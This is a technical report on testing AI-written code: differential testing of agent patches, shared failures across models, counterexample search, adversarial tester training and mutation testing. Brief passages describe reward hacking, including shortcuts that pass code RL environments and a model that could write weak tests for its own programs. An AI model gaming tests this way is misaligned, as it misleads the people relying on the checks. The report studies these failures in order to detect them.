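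Decimal arithmetic causes small differences too, because computers round at each step and the order of the steps affects the result. DIGITAL's generated programs therefore printed decimal numbers to only a few significant digits. This removed uninteresting differences but would also have hidden any compiler bug that affected only the later digits.

A loose tolerance can hide large errors. Suppose two programs add up a million one-dollar payments and the tester accepts totals within 0.1% of each other. The candidate program could skip 1,000 payments and still pass. Totals computed in whole cents should match exactly.

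The right tolerance also depends on the quantity being compared. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers worked independently and were all given a function that compared numbers with limited precision. Four of them used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. An angle of 0.001 radians has a cosine of 0.9999995, so a function that ignores differences below one millionth would report that the cosine equals 1, even though it would report that the angle differs from zero.

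A tester should therefore set a separate tolerance for each quantity, based on how much error the user can accept. Widening a tolerance after a candidate fails has the same problem as narrowing the specification after a failure.

### PatchDiff

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) used differential testing to check 877 patches that had already passed the fixed test suite in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three systems: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

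The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the issue, so 68 of these patches passed it but failed the project's full test suite. One Django patch, for example, changed how the program encoded session data in an older format, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the data.

They then built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that gives different results on the agent's patch and the human patch. It works in four steps:

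1. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chains of function calls that lead to the patched code. From these it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the patch.
2. For each function, it shows a language model both patches and the related code, and asks for tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. The model writes ten test files.
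3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail on both, the model gets two chances to repair it so that the tests pass on the human patch.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times on each version. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other, which removes most tests with unstable results.

PatchDiff flagged 260 patches (29.6%), 215 of which had passed all the project's own tests. It missed 23 of the 68 patches that those tests had caught, so even with the human patch as a reference, it could not replace the existing tests.

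One of the flagged patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. Creating an ordinary point with the `evaluate` setting turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The human patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off, which stopped the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, and only the code with the human patch rejected it.

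### A difference rate is not an error rate

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, six fixed it only for some inputs, three made unnecessary changes that altered other behavior, and two contained plain coding errors. Of the four correct patches, two differed only because the human patch included a change unrelated to the issue, and two differed only on invalid inputs.

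The 51 undecided patches differed from the human patches in ways that their issues didn't address. One issue concerned an error when saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent's patch let users save the figure, but the reloaded figure's link to its drawing surface was empty. The human patch kept the link available. It was unclear from the issue whether users needed the link.

The 29.6% figure therefore measures how often PatchDiff found a difference, not how often the agents were wrong. It also depends on the model PatchDiff used, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might flag more patches even if the number of wrong patches stayed the same.

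The hand-checked sample allows a rough estimate of the error rate. If the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 holds for all flagged patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Adding the 23 that only the project's own tests caught gives 97, or about 11% of the 877. This counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The 11% estimate is close to the lower estimates from other studies of SWE-bench, but the upper figure shows how much the error rate depends on requirements that nobody wrote down.

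Wu and colleagues recommend reporting differences separately from confirmed errors for this reason. The same distinction matters in an acceptance test, because a team that rejected all 77 patches would have rejected 22 that were certainly wrong and at least 4 that were correct. A better rule is to check each difference against the specification and reject the candidate only if the specification shows it is wrong. The type of difference may help a team decide what to check first, since 8 of the 22 wrong patches failed because of an extra change that the human patch didn't make.

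### Choosing among several candidates

When several agents have submitted patches for the same issue, a tester can compare them without a human reference patch by looking for a test that some pass and others fail. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had a language model revise a project's tests until at least one separated the candidates in this way. The model could write new tests, update old ones whose expected results the fix should change, and delete obsolete ones. It had up to eight attempts and received a short summary of approaches that had repeatedly failed. A second model then used the results to choose a patch.

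On SWE-bench Verified, TestGRAD chose among patches from four agents and solved 84.2% of the tasks, compared with 79.2% for the best agent alone. Choosing whichever patch passed the most generated tests solved 80.8%. This rule did worse than TestGRAD because a wrong patch can pass many weak tests while a correct one fails an outdated test. Having a model compare the patches without running them did no better than the best single agent.

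The choice mattered on only 84 of the 500 tasks, because on the rest either all four patches passed the benchmark's tests or none did. TestGRAD picked a passing patch on 70 of the 84, while a random choice would have done so on about 45. On another 65 tasks, every candidate failed the benchmark's tests, and TestGRAD chose one anyway. A method for picking the best candidate therefore still needs a separate test of whether to accept it. Some of the 70 passing patches may also have been wrong, because the benchmark's tests can miss errors.

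### Replaying real traffic

If a program already has users, their requests can serve as test inputs. The tester can send a copy of each request to the new version, compare its response with the old version's, and return only the old version's response to the user. The new version needs its own copy of the data, and it must not repeat actions such as charging a card.

The monitoring company Datadog used a similar setup when an agent rewrote Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, is the company's own account. The agent produced a working server within a few hours. The server passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, such as error messages that differed from Redis's.

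The team first ran a simple in-memory table alongside the server and compared responses after every operation. This caught basic errors but couldn't test timing-dependent behavior, so the team added simulations that injected faults. Later, in a staging environment, it sent the same workload to the new servers and to a group running Redis 8.4.

Datadog reports that response times were similar but that the new version used eight times as much memory. The agent then cut that by 87%, to roughly the level of Redis. Keles and colleagues don't say how many responses differed under the shared workload, so the account is better evidence about speed and memory than about correctness. Datadog sells the kind of monitoring that the article recommends.

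Real traffic contains combinations that a tester might never think of, and it shows which differences would affect users. It rarely contains extreme values, though. If no current caller passes 2,147,483,647, replaying a year of requests would not expose candidate B.

### When both versions are wrong

Comparing two programs doesn't reveal an error if both give the same wrong answer. In the 1980s, some engineers argued that independently written programs would hardly ever do this, so a tester could assume the output was right whenever two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption.

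In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

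About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 language models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 did not fail on any of a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

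Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs from different languages and 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

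Some of the counted failures were not clearly mistakes. The specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the required tolerance. Some programs failed only because they measured the angle differently from the reference program.

A second program can still be useful when failures overlap. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer, which corrected unusual mistakes but not common ones. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

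*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed values, the share rose to 71.8%. This is a problem for differential testing because a search most needs a reliable reference on edge cases.

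The results also suggest that a different model should write the second version. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Most of the 12 models were small or fairly old, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

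### Errors shared by language models

The same problem arises when one language model checks another's answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the share of false statements that both accept is

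p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by shared weaknesses. If each model accepts 10% of false statements, both accept 1% of them when ρ is 0 and 4.2% when ρ is 0.36.

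The 0.36 is the average correlation between models of the same family, measured with simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Between different families it was 0.26, which would lower the 4.2% in this example to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the 4.2% to 2.9%. In the measurements, switching families lowered the share of false statements that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An accurate checker therefore helps more than one that merely comes from a different company.

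The evidence on whether better models make more distinctive mistakes is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures in stronger models' programs overlapped less with other models' failures. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result rules out the other.

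Polling many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Legal questions are very different from code, but in both cases a vote can pick the wrong answer when many models make the same mistake.

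For code, the second version can also use a method that makes the likely mistake harder to repeat. Suppose an agent writes a program that sorts and merges integer intervals, but overlooks the rule that adjacent intervals must be merged, and the program returns [1,3] and [4,6] separately. Another sorting program by the same model could easily do the same. A program that instead marks every integer the intervals cover returns [1,6] even if its author never thought about adjacent intervals, because the marked integers run from 1 to 6 without a gap.

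## Language models that search for counterexamples

Property-based libraries and fuzzers find failures by trying large numbers of inputs. A language model can read the candidate first, identify a likely bug, and build an input to trigger it. In the interval task, candidate A's merging line sets `last_end` to the end of the later interval. This is harmless unless the later interval ends first, so a model that reads this line can try a nested pair such as [1,10], [2,3].

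Random search would find this fault almost as quickly. Candidate B is a better example of why reading the code helps, because uniform random draws almost never expose its fault. Anyone who notices that the program adds 1 to a 32-bit number will want to try 2,147,483,647. Reading helps most when only rare inputs cause a failure, provided the reader spots the fault.

The systems in this section take one program and produce an input that breaks it. This is a narrower job than writing properties for a library to check, or looking for vulnerabilities across a whole codebase, as in Google's comparison with a fuzzer. Most of the evidence comes from programming contests. On the site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's solution by reading it and submitting an input on which it fails. The site also has a huge number of programs already known to be wrong, so researchers can measure how many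 of them a model breaks.

### From a guess to a confirmed failure

A typical system works in a loop:

1. The model reads the specification and the candidate, and suggests a fault.
2. It writes an input that should trigger the fault, or a program that prints one.
3. A validator, which is a separate program, checks that the input is valid.
4. A sandbox runs the candidate on the input.
5. The system compares the result with a trusted answer, for example from a program known to be correct.
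6. If the input was invalid or the candidate handled it correctly, the model sees the result and tries again until its budget runs out.

Because the model writes a program in step 2, it can create inputs too long for any model to write out directly, such as a network with a million points. If the interval specification set a time limit, a two-line program could print 100,000 separate intervals and expose a candidate that is too slow because it compares every pair.

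*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) requires its agent, when it judges a solution wrong, to submit Python code that prints an input that makes the solution fail. The code must print the same input every time, so any random choices need a fixed seed. This suits acceptance testing because the developer of the agent being tested can reproduce the failure without trusting the model that found it.

In *Solvita*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built this kind of attack into a system that writes its own solutions. The attacking agent can try unusual cases, inputs of the maximum size, and inputs designed to confuse hashing, a technique for comparing data quickly. If one kind of attack fails, the agent tries another before declaring the solution safe. With the model GPT-5.4, the whole system solved 82.4% of the problems in a contest benchmark, compared with 40.0% for a single attempt. The system also plans,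 writes tests and repairs its code, so the attacks account for only part of that gain.

### How often models succeed

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) introduced an early benchmark, REFUTE, in *Can Language Models Falsify?* It contains 324 contest problems, each with a subtly wrong solution. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found a valid counterexample for only 9.3% of them when it answered directly and 8.6% as an agent that could run code. The same model could solve an estimated 48.7% of the problems from scratch.

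Giving the model a correct solution did not change its success rate of 9.3%, evidently because the model still had to find an input on which the wrong program behaved differently. Another main cause of bad counterexamples was errors in the slow brute-force programs that models often wrote to calculate the right answer.

These figures describe models from early 2025. Later studies report much higher success rates, but they used different incorrect programs and rules, so the increase doesn't measure progress on the same task.

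Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, collected 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, with 200 wrong submissions for each. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has two tasks. In the first, the model sees only the problem and writes general inputs meant to catch as many wrong submissions as possible. In the second, it sees one wrong submission and has a single input with which to break it. Two experienced contest programmers did both tasks for 20 of the problems. The table gives the share of wrong submissions exposed:

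| Tester | One general input | Twenty general inputs | One input aimed at the program shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Reading the program helped the human experts greatly but did not seem to help the models. Only three of the 19 models in the study scored higher on the second task, where they saw the code, than with one general input. The second task used a selected subset of the submissions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, a team using one of these models would have caught more faults by asking for twenty general inputs than by showing it the code and asking for one.

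The best model, Qwen3-32B, also had trouble with slow programs. It found counterexamples for 52% of the submissions that gave wrong answers, but only about 21% of those that ran out of time.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models tools and several attempts to break wrong submissions that an existing set of tests had accepted. Before attacking a submission, the model could run it on small inputs to check a suspicion, or use Python to calculate whether an intermediate value would overflow. An attack counted only if the input was valid, a trusted solution handled it correctly, and the submission failed on it.

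DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the targets, but only 23.8% with its reasoning mode turned off. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, GPT-5-Mini's rate fell to 46.6% without the chance to revise a failed attack and to 49.9% without the separate step that analyzes the code. Feedback from failed attempts therefore contributed more than the initial diagnosis.

Some programs compare long texts by turning each into a number and comparing the numbers, which fails if two different texts produce the same number. Random texts almost never do, so random search is unlikely to find the error. But when the program uses a fixed formula, a specialized attack can calculate two texts that produce the same number. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used this technique, and the attack broke all of them.

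When Shi and colleagues added their successful inputs to the existing tests, the detection rate on ordinary problems rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the share of correct submissions that passed fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. The attacks targeted wrong submissions from the same dataset, so the new tests would probably catch a smaller share of faults in programs they were not written against.

Programming contests suit this method unusually well because each problem states exact limits on its input, each candidate is a single short program, and a trusted solution is available. An agent's patch to a large project usually has none of these advantages, so measurements on real patches, such as those in SWEPatchTest, are needed to show how much of the benefit carries over.

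### Checking a model's counterexample

A model that reports a failure can be wrong about whether the input it chose is valid, what the candidate does with that input, or what the candidate should have done. A tester has to check all three before rejecting any work.

Invalid inputs are common. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million test inputs in CodeContests, an older dataset whose makers had generated many tests by mutating existing ones, and found that only 67.1% were valid. For more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected nearly every correct submission, both because some inputs were invalid and because the dataset accepted only one answer even when a problem had several.

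Two agents build the improved dataset, both working from the same problem statement. One writes a generator for the inputs, and the other writes a validator to check them. When an input fails, the validator reports which rule it broke, and the first agent revises the generator. The system also tests the validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, all of which it should accept.

This reveals a validator that is too strict, but not one that omits a rule. A validator for the interval task that doesn't compare starts with ends would accept every valid sample, but it would also accept [9,2], and the tester might then reject a correct program for crashing on that input. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to catch this kind of mistake.

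Before attacking any submission, CodeHacker writes an invalid input that the validator might wrongly accept and a valid but unusual one that it might wrongly reject. It also attacks the answer checker, using plausible wrong answers and unusual right ones. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on the hardest problems.

On problems with several right answers, correcting the validators slightly lowered the share of wrong submissions that the tests rejected, from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some wrong programs had been failing only on invalid inputs.

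A valid input still has to be run, because models are unreliable at predicting what code will do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model write tests to block known shortcuts. A useful test had to pass a known-good patch and fail the shortcut. A second model predicted that 92 of the pairings it judged would work this way. Running the code gave a conclusive result for 61 of these, and the prediction was wrong for 30 of the 61. The test failed the good patch in 14 cases and passed the shortcut in 16.

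Running the code shows what the candidate does, but not what it should do. Of the 105 model-written tests in the same study that gave a clear pass or fail on the known-good patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some used a wrong import path or repeated an argument, and others expected the opposite of what the documentation described. The researchers could tell that these tests were wrong because they knew the patch was good, but a team deciding whether to accept new work would have seen only that the work failed.

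The tester therefore needs a reason for the expected answer that doesn't depend on the model's claim. In a contest, a trusted solution provides that reason. If there is no trusted solution, the tester can point to the part of the specification that the output violates. For the nested pair, candidate A's output leaves out the integer 4, which anyone can check in a few seconds.

An expected answer is much harder to check for a list of 10,000 intervals than for a short one, so the model should first try to reproduce the failure on a small input. When a model must supply the right answer itself, CodeHacker similarly restricts it to tiny inputs, requires step-by-step working, and has a second model check the result, although both models can misinterpret the problem in the same way.

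### Training a tester against a coder

A model can also learn to find faults through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and training favors those that get a higher reward. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models together with opposed rewards. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass more tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when those programs fail.

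If failures were all that counted, the tester could simply write tests that no program could pass. Code-A1 therefore runs every test on a known correct solution before using it. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. If only the expected answer is wrong, it substitutes the correct solution's answer, but the tester still loses reward for the mistake. In the simplest case, the tester's reward is

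R = αV + (1 − α)(1 − p),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid, p is the share of the checked tests that the coder's program passes, and α sets the balance between them. The researchers used α = 0.5. If 80% of the tests are valid and the program passes half of the checked ones, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. With α = 1, the tester learned to write trivial tests. With α = 0, training became unstable because nothing rewarded a correct prediction.

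The system also saves tests that earlier programs failed. The coder has to keep passing these, and the tester gets a higher reward for new tests that are harder than the saved ones. Without the saved tests, the coder tended to repeat mistakes it had already fixed.

Using separate models to write the code and the tests lets the tester read the code safely. If one model wrote both, it could earn reward by writing weak tests for its own programs. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the code during testing, but then the tests could not target a particular program's faults.

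One training problem was to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests but could report the same set more than once. The tester missed this bug before training, but afterward it tried lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, for which the only correct set is −2, 1, 1.

The coders improved only slightly more than they did with human-written tests. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 57.0% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 56.2%. The largest, with 7 billion, averaged 70.7%, compared with 70.4%. Hiding the code from the tester lowered the smallest coder's average to 55.0%, so reading the code helped here.

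Training raised the accuracy of the largest tester's tests from 28% to 37% and the share of mutants they caught from 30% to 36%. At that accuracy, someone would still need to check the tests before using them to reject work.

Code-A1 needs a known correct solution for every training problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might replace it, but separately written programs often make the same mistakes. *ATGen* (2025) also needs a reliable source of right answers, because it trains its tester on programs that pass the tester's latest test but fail a trusted suite. *RM-RF* (2026) describes CURE, in which the coder and the tester learn from each other without any known correct code. A 3-billion-parameter Code-A1 model outperformed a 7-billion-parameter CURE model at both coding and testing, but the two started from different base models, so the result doesn't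 show how much the correct solutions helped.

After training, the tester can write tests for problems that have no known solution. The researchers had the 3-billion-parameter coder write 16 programs for each problem, and the tester write 16 sets of tests from the problem description alone. They then chose the program that passed the most tests. This raised the coder's average from 66.2% to 67.8%. An untrained tester raised it to 67.5%, so most of the improvement came from choosing among 16 programs.

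### Counterexamples to mathematical statements

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a counterexample without a trusted solution. For example, the absolute value function |x| refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, because it is continuous but not differentiable at 0, where it has a sharp corner. A computer can't confirm this by trying every value of x, because there are infinitely many, but it can check a proof of both properties.

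In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove that they work. The second model writes its proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Few problems of this kind existed for training, so the researchers made their own by removing conditions from known theorems. For example, every even number greater than 2 is not prime. Without the words "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is both even and prime. In general, the original theorem has the form

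∀x: H₁(x) ∧ H₂(x) ⇒ C(x),

and removing the condition H₁ leaves the model to prove

∃x: H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x).

From about 322,000 theorems, this produced 575,000 candidate problems. Some have no solution, because the original theorem may remain true without the condition.

Any counterexample has to violate the removed condition, as in the example, where 2 is not greater than 2. Training therefore gives partial credit for proving that some x violates the condition, even if the full proof fails. This raised the first-attempt success rate on validation problems from about 43% to 49%.

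On a benchmark of 1,058 problems based on textbook counterexamples, the trained models solved 222 on the first attempt. The best of the other models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127. With nine attempts, the totals were 302 and 224. Some of the problems contain errors from their translation into Lean, so a perfect score may be impossible. The comparison covered only models from 2025.

The proving model sometimes used a different counterexample from the one proposed. The proof still refutes the statement, but training then rewards a proposal that may have been wrong.

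A proof checker also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Li and colleagues thank a reader for finding an error in how they had formulated the counterexample target. Such errors are easy to make. Someone looking for a number that is both even and prime might state the goal in Lean as "there is a number n such that, if n is even, then n is prime." The number 9 satisfies this statement because it isn't even, so Lean would accept the proof although 9 is neither even nor prime.

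## Measuring the tester on known right and wrong work

When a search finds no failure, either the candidate is correct or the tester missed the fault. To find out what a clean result is worth, a team can run the same tester on work that it already knows to be right or wrong:

1. Collect correct candidates that solve the task in different ways.
2. Collect wrong candidates, including real failures and programs with planted faults.
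3. Run the tester on all of them, with the budget it will have when it judges new work.
4. Record the detection rate (the share of wrong candidates it rejects) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct candidates it rejects).
5. Investigate every rejection of a correct candidate, repair the test responsible, and measure again on candidates that played no part in the repair.

Neither rate is enough alone. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) calls the detection rate meaningless without the other. For example, Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems where the old CodeContests tests rejected nearly every correct submission. On those problems, the tests also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions, so the detection rate alone would look excellent.

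The tests in *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, accept every correct solution its makers collected and reject every incorrect one. They could still miss a fault in a new program if no solution in the collection had that fault.

New work rarely comes with a known correct version, so a team can measure the tester on earlier tasks from the same codebase, using the changes the team accepted and its record of bugs found later. The rates apply to that kind of work and may not hold for an unusual task.

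### Correct candidates that differ in design

A tester can reject a correct program because it treats a detail of another correct program as a requirement. Suppose a test for the interval task checks that the caller's list keeps its order. The test would reject a correct program that sorts the list in place, which the specification doesn't forbid. If every program in the correct pool copies the list before sorting it, measuring the tester on that pool won't reveal the mistake.

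*SWEPatchTest* describes a bug in the database Redis. A script could turn a large number into scientific notation, which one Redis command doesn't accept. One correct patch changed how the script code formats numbers, and another changed a conversion rule in a separate library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but a test that requires a call to a particular helper function might reject one of them.

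Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had language models write test suites for the short Python tasks in HumanEval and ran them on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong programs, all written by models from the Qwen family. When a suite written by a Qwen model accepted one known correct program, it seldom rejected the other correct ones. In one set of these suites, the false rejection rate was 1.0% on the Qwen programs but 6.4% on correct programs by models from three other families. Those programs were just as correct, so the low rate came partly from similar style within the Qwen family.

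### Repairing tests that reject correct work

Before filtering, the test suites in that study rejected 94% to 99.8% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. In a closer look at 164 suites, 70% ran properly but contained wrong expected answers.

Older models wrote these test suites without step-by-step reasoning. On a sample of 80 tasks, the suites Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without reasoning accepted 49% of correct programs, and those it wrote with reasoning accepted 79%. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1.

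Chen and colleagues discarded any test suite that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92%, depending on the model, to 5% or less, but it left only 5% to 39% of the suites.

Many more suites became usable when the researchers replaced each wrong expected value with the value a known correct program returned. For one model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of the wrong programs. The model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the answers. Every suite that still failed included an invented requirement that the program raise an error on inputs not mentioned in the task, which replacing expected values could not fix.

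The researchers measured the repaired suites on programs that the repair hadn't used. Otherwise the result would have been circular, because a test whose expected answers come from a program will accept that program.

Solutions labeled correct are sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 problems, and on 134 of them some supposedly correct solutions then failed. If several different tests reject the same group of solutions, those solutions probably share a fault, but if a single test rejects many solutions labeled correct, the test is more likely to be too slow, ambiguous or outside the specification. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions that had been passing and rejected three that had been labeled correct. A manual check found that those three labels were wrong.

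### Mutation testing

Real failures are the best wrong candidates, but a team may not have many. Mutation testing produces them automatically. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<=` with `<` or deleting a line, and each changed version is a mutant. A test suite "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is

killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

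where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original. Here are six mutants of the correct interval program and the verdicts of the five fixed tests from the beginning of this report:

| Change to the correct program | Input that exposes it | Five fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Compares with `last_end` instead of `last_end + 1` | [1,3], [4,6] | killed |
| Compares with `last_end + 2` | [1,3], [5,6] | missed |
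| Always takes the later interval's end (candidate A) | [1,10], [2,3] | missed |
| Takes the smaller end instead of the larger | [1,3], [2,6] | killed |
| Doesn't sort | [8,10], [1,2] | killed |
| Sorts by start only, ignoring the ends | none | equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent because intervals with the same start always merge, and taking the larger end gives the same result in either order. Excluding it, the tests score 3 out of 5, or 60%. Someone who didn't notice the equivalence would report 3 out of 6, or 50%, and no test could raise that score to 100%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that this leads developers to doubt adequate test suites.

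No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, so someone usually has to inspect the surviving mutants. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, avoids the problem by using hand-picked mutants that each violate the stated properties. The score also depends on whether the total includes mutants in code that no test runs. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one set of property tests scores 26% with those mutants included and 41% without them.

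The surviving mutants are often more useful than the score because they show what the tests lack. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses mutants to grade test suites that agents write from specifications. One agent's suite ran a program only on a single input file, so it missed a mutant that a test with two files exposed. The agents often tested the main functions but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs.

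A tester can get a full score and still be unable to find some kinds of fault. A property-based test with endpoints from 0 to 9 would almost certainly kill all five non-equivalent mutants in the table within 100 inputs. But it could never reject candidate B, whose fault is in the size of its integers. None of the six changes affects integer size.

The mutants also have to come from a program known to be correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java methods with real bugs. When the models had seen the corrected code, mutation scores were informative about which models' tests found more real bugs. Mutation testing didn't apply when the models had seen the faulty code, because it needs tests that pass on the unmutated code, which excludes the tests that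 expose the bug. A team that planted mutants in an agent's unreviewed candidate would have the same problem.

Earlier studies of tests written mostly by people found that the link between mutation scores and real bugs largely disappears when test suites are the same size. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this effect in tests written by language models, so the earlier result may not apply to those tests.

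### Planted faults are often easier to find

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time on programs with planted bugs. In 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs. Most of the missed bugs were in a single image decoder and may have been impossible to trigger. The same programs contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported, and the fuzzers found none of them.

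The main planting tool followed a sample input through the program and added bugs along its path. This ensured that some input could trigger each bug, but it also put the bugs close to code that is easy to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs that the researchers traced by hand were at least two functions further in.

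The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Most of the real bugs were noticeable only with AddressSanitizer, and the fuzzers ran without it. In one program, all 17 real bugs the researchers considered needed command-line options that the experiment didn't use. People had also tested these programs heavily, so the easy bugs were already gone. An agent's new code hasn't had that testing, so its faults may be closer in difficulty to planted ones.

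It is still safer to treat a detection rate on planted faults as optimistic and to report it separately from the rate on real failures. Choosing harder faults also helps. SWE-ABS looked for mutants that the existing tests missed. Jing and colleagues selected their planted bugs the same way, so even the best model in their study found only 83% of them.

### SWEPatchTest

*SWEPatchTest*, released in October 2026, measures both rates on real agent patches. The researchers started with 1,144 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. They used a language model, with manual review, to remove tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation. They then removed tasks that were easy for existing test-writing systems, which left 619 tasks in ten programming languages.

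The researchers collected patches from 23 models and ran the official tests on each patch. Those that passed went into the correct pool, and those that failed went into the incorrect pool. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 varied patches per pool. This left 82,579 patches, with 27,749 counted as correct (about 45 per task) and 54,830 as incorrect (about 89 per task).

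An agent writes a test suite for each task, which then runs on the original code, on the human reference patch and on every patch in both pools. For task *i*, g<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the suite fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch, and 0 otherwise. The share of incorrect patches that it rejects is w<sub>i</sub>, and the share of correct patches that it accepts is c<sub>i</sub>. With N = 619 tasks, the four measures are:

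- Gold Recognition Rate: GRR = (1/N) Σ g<sub>i</sub>
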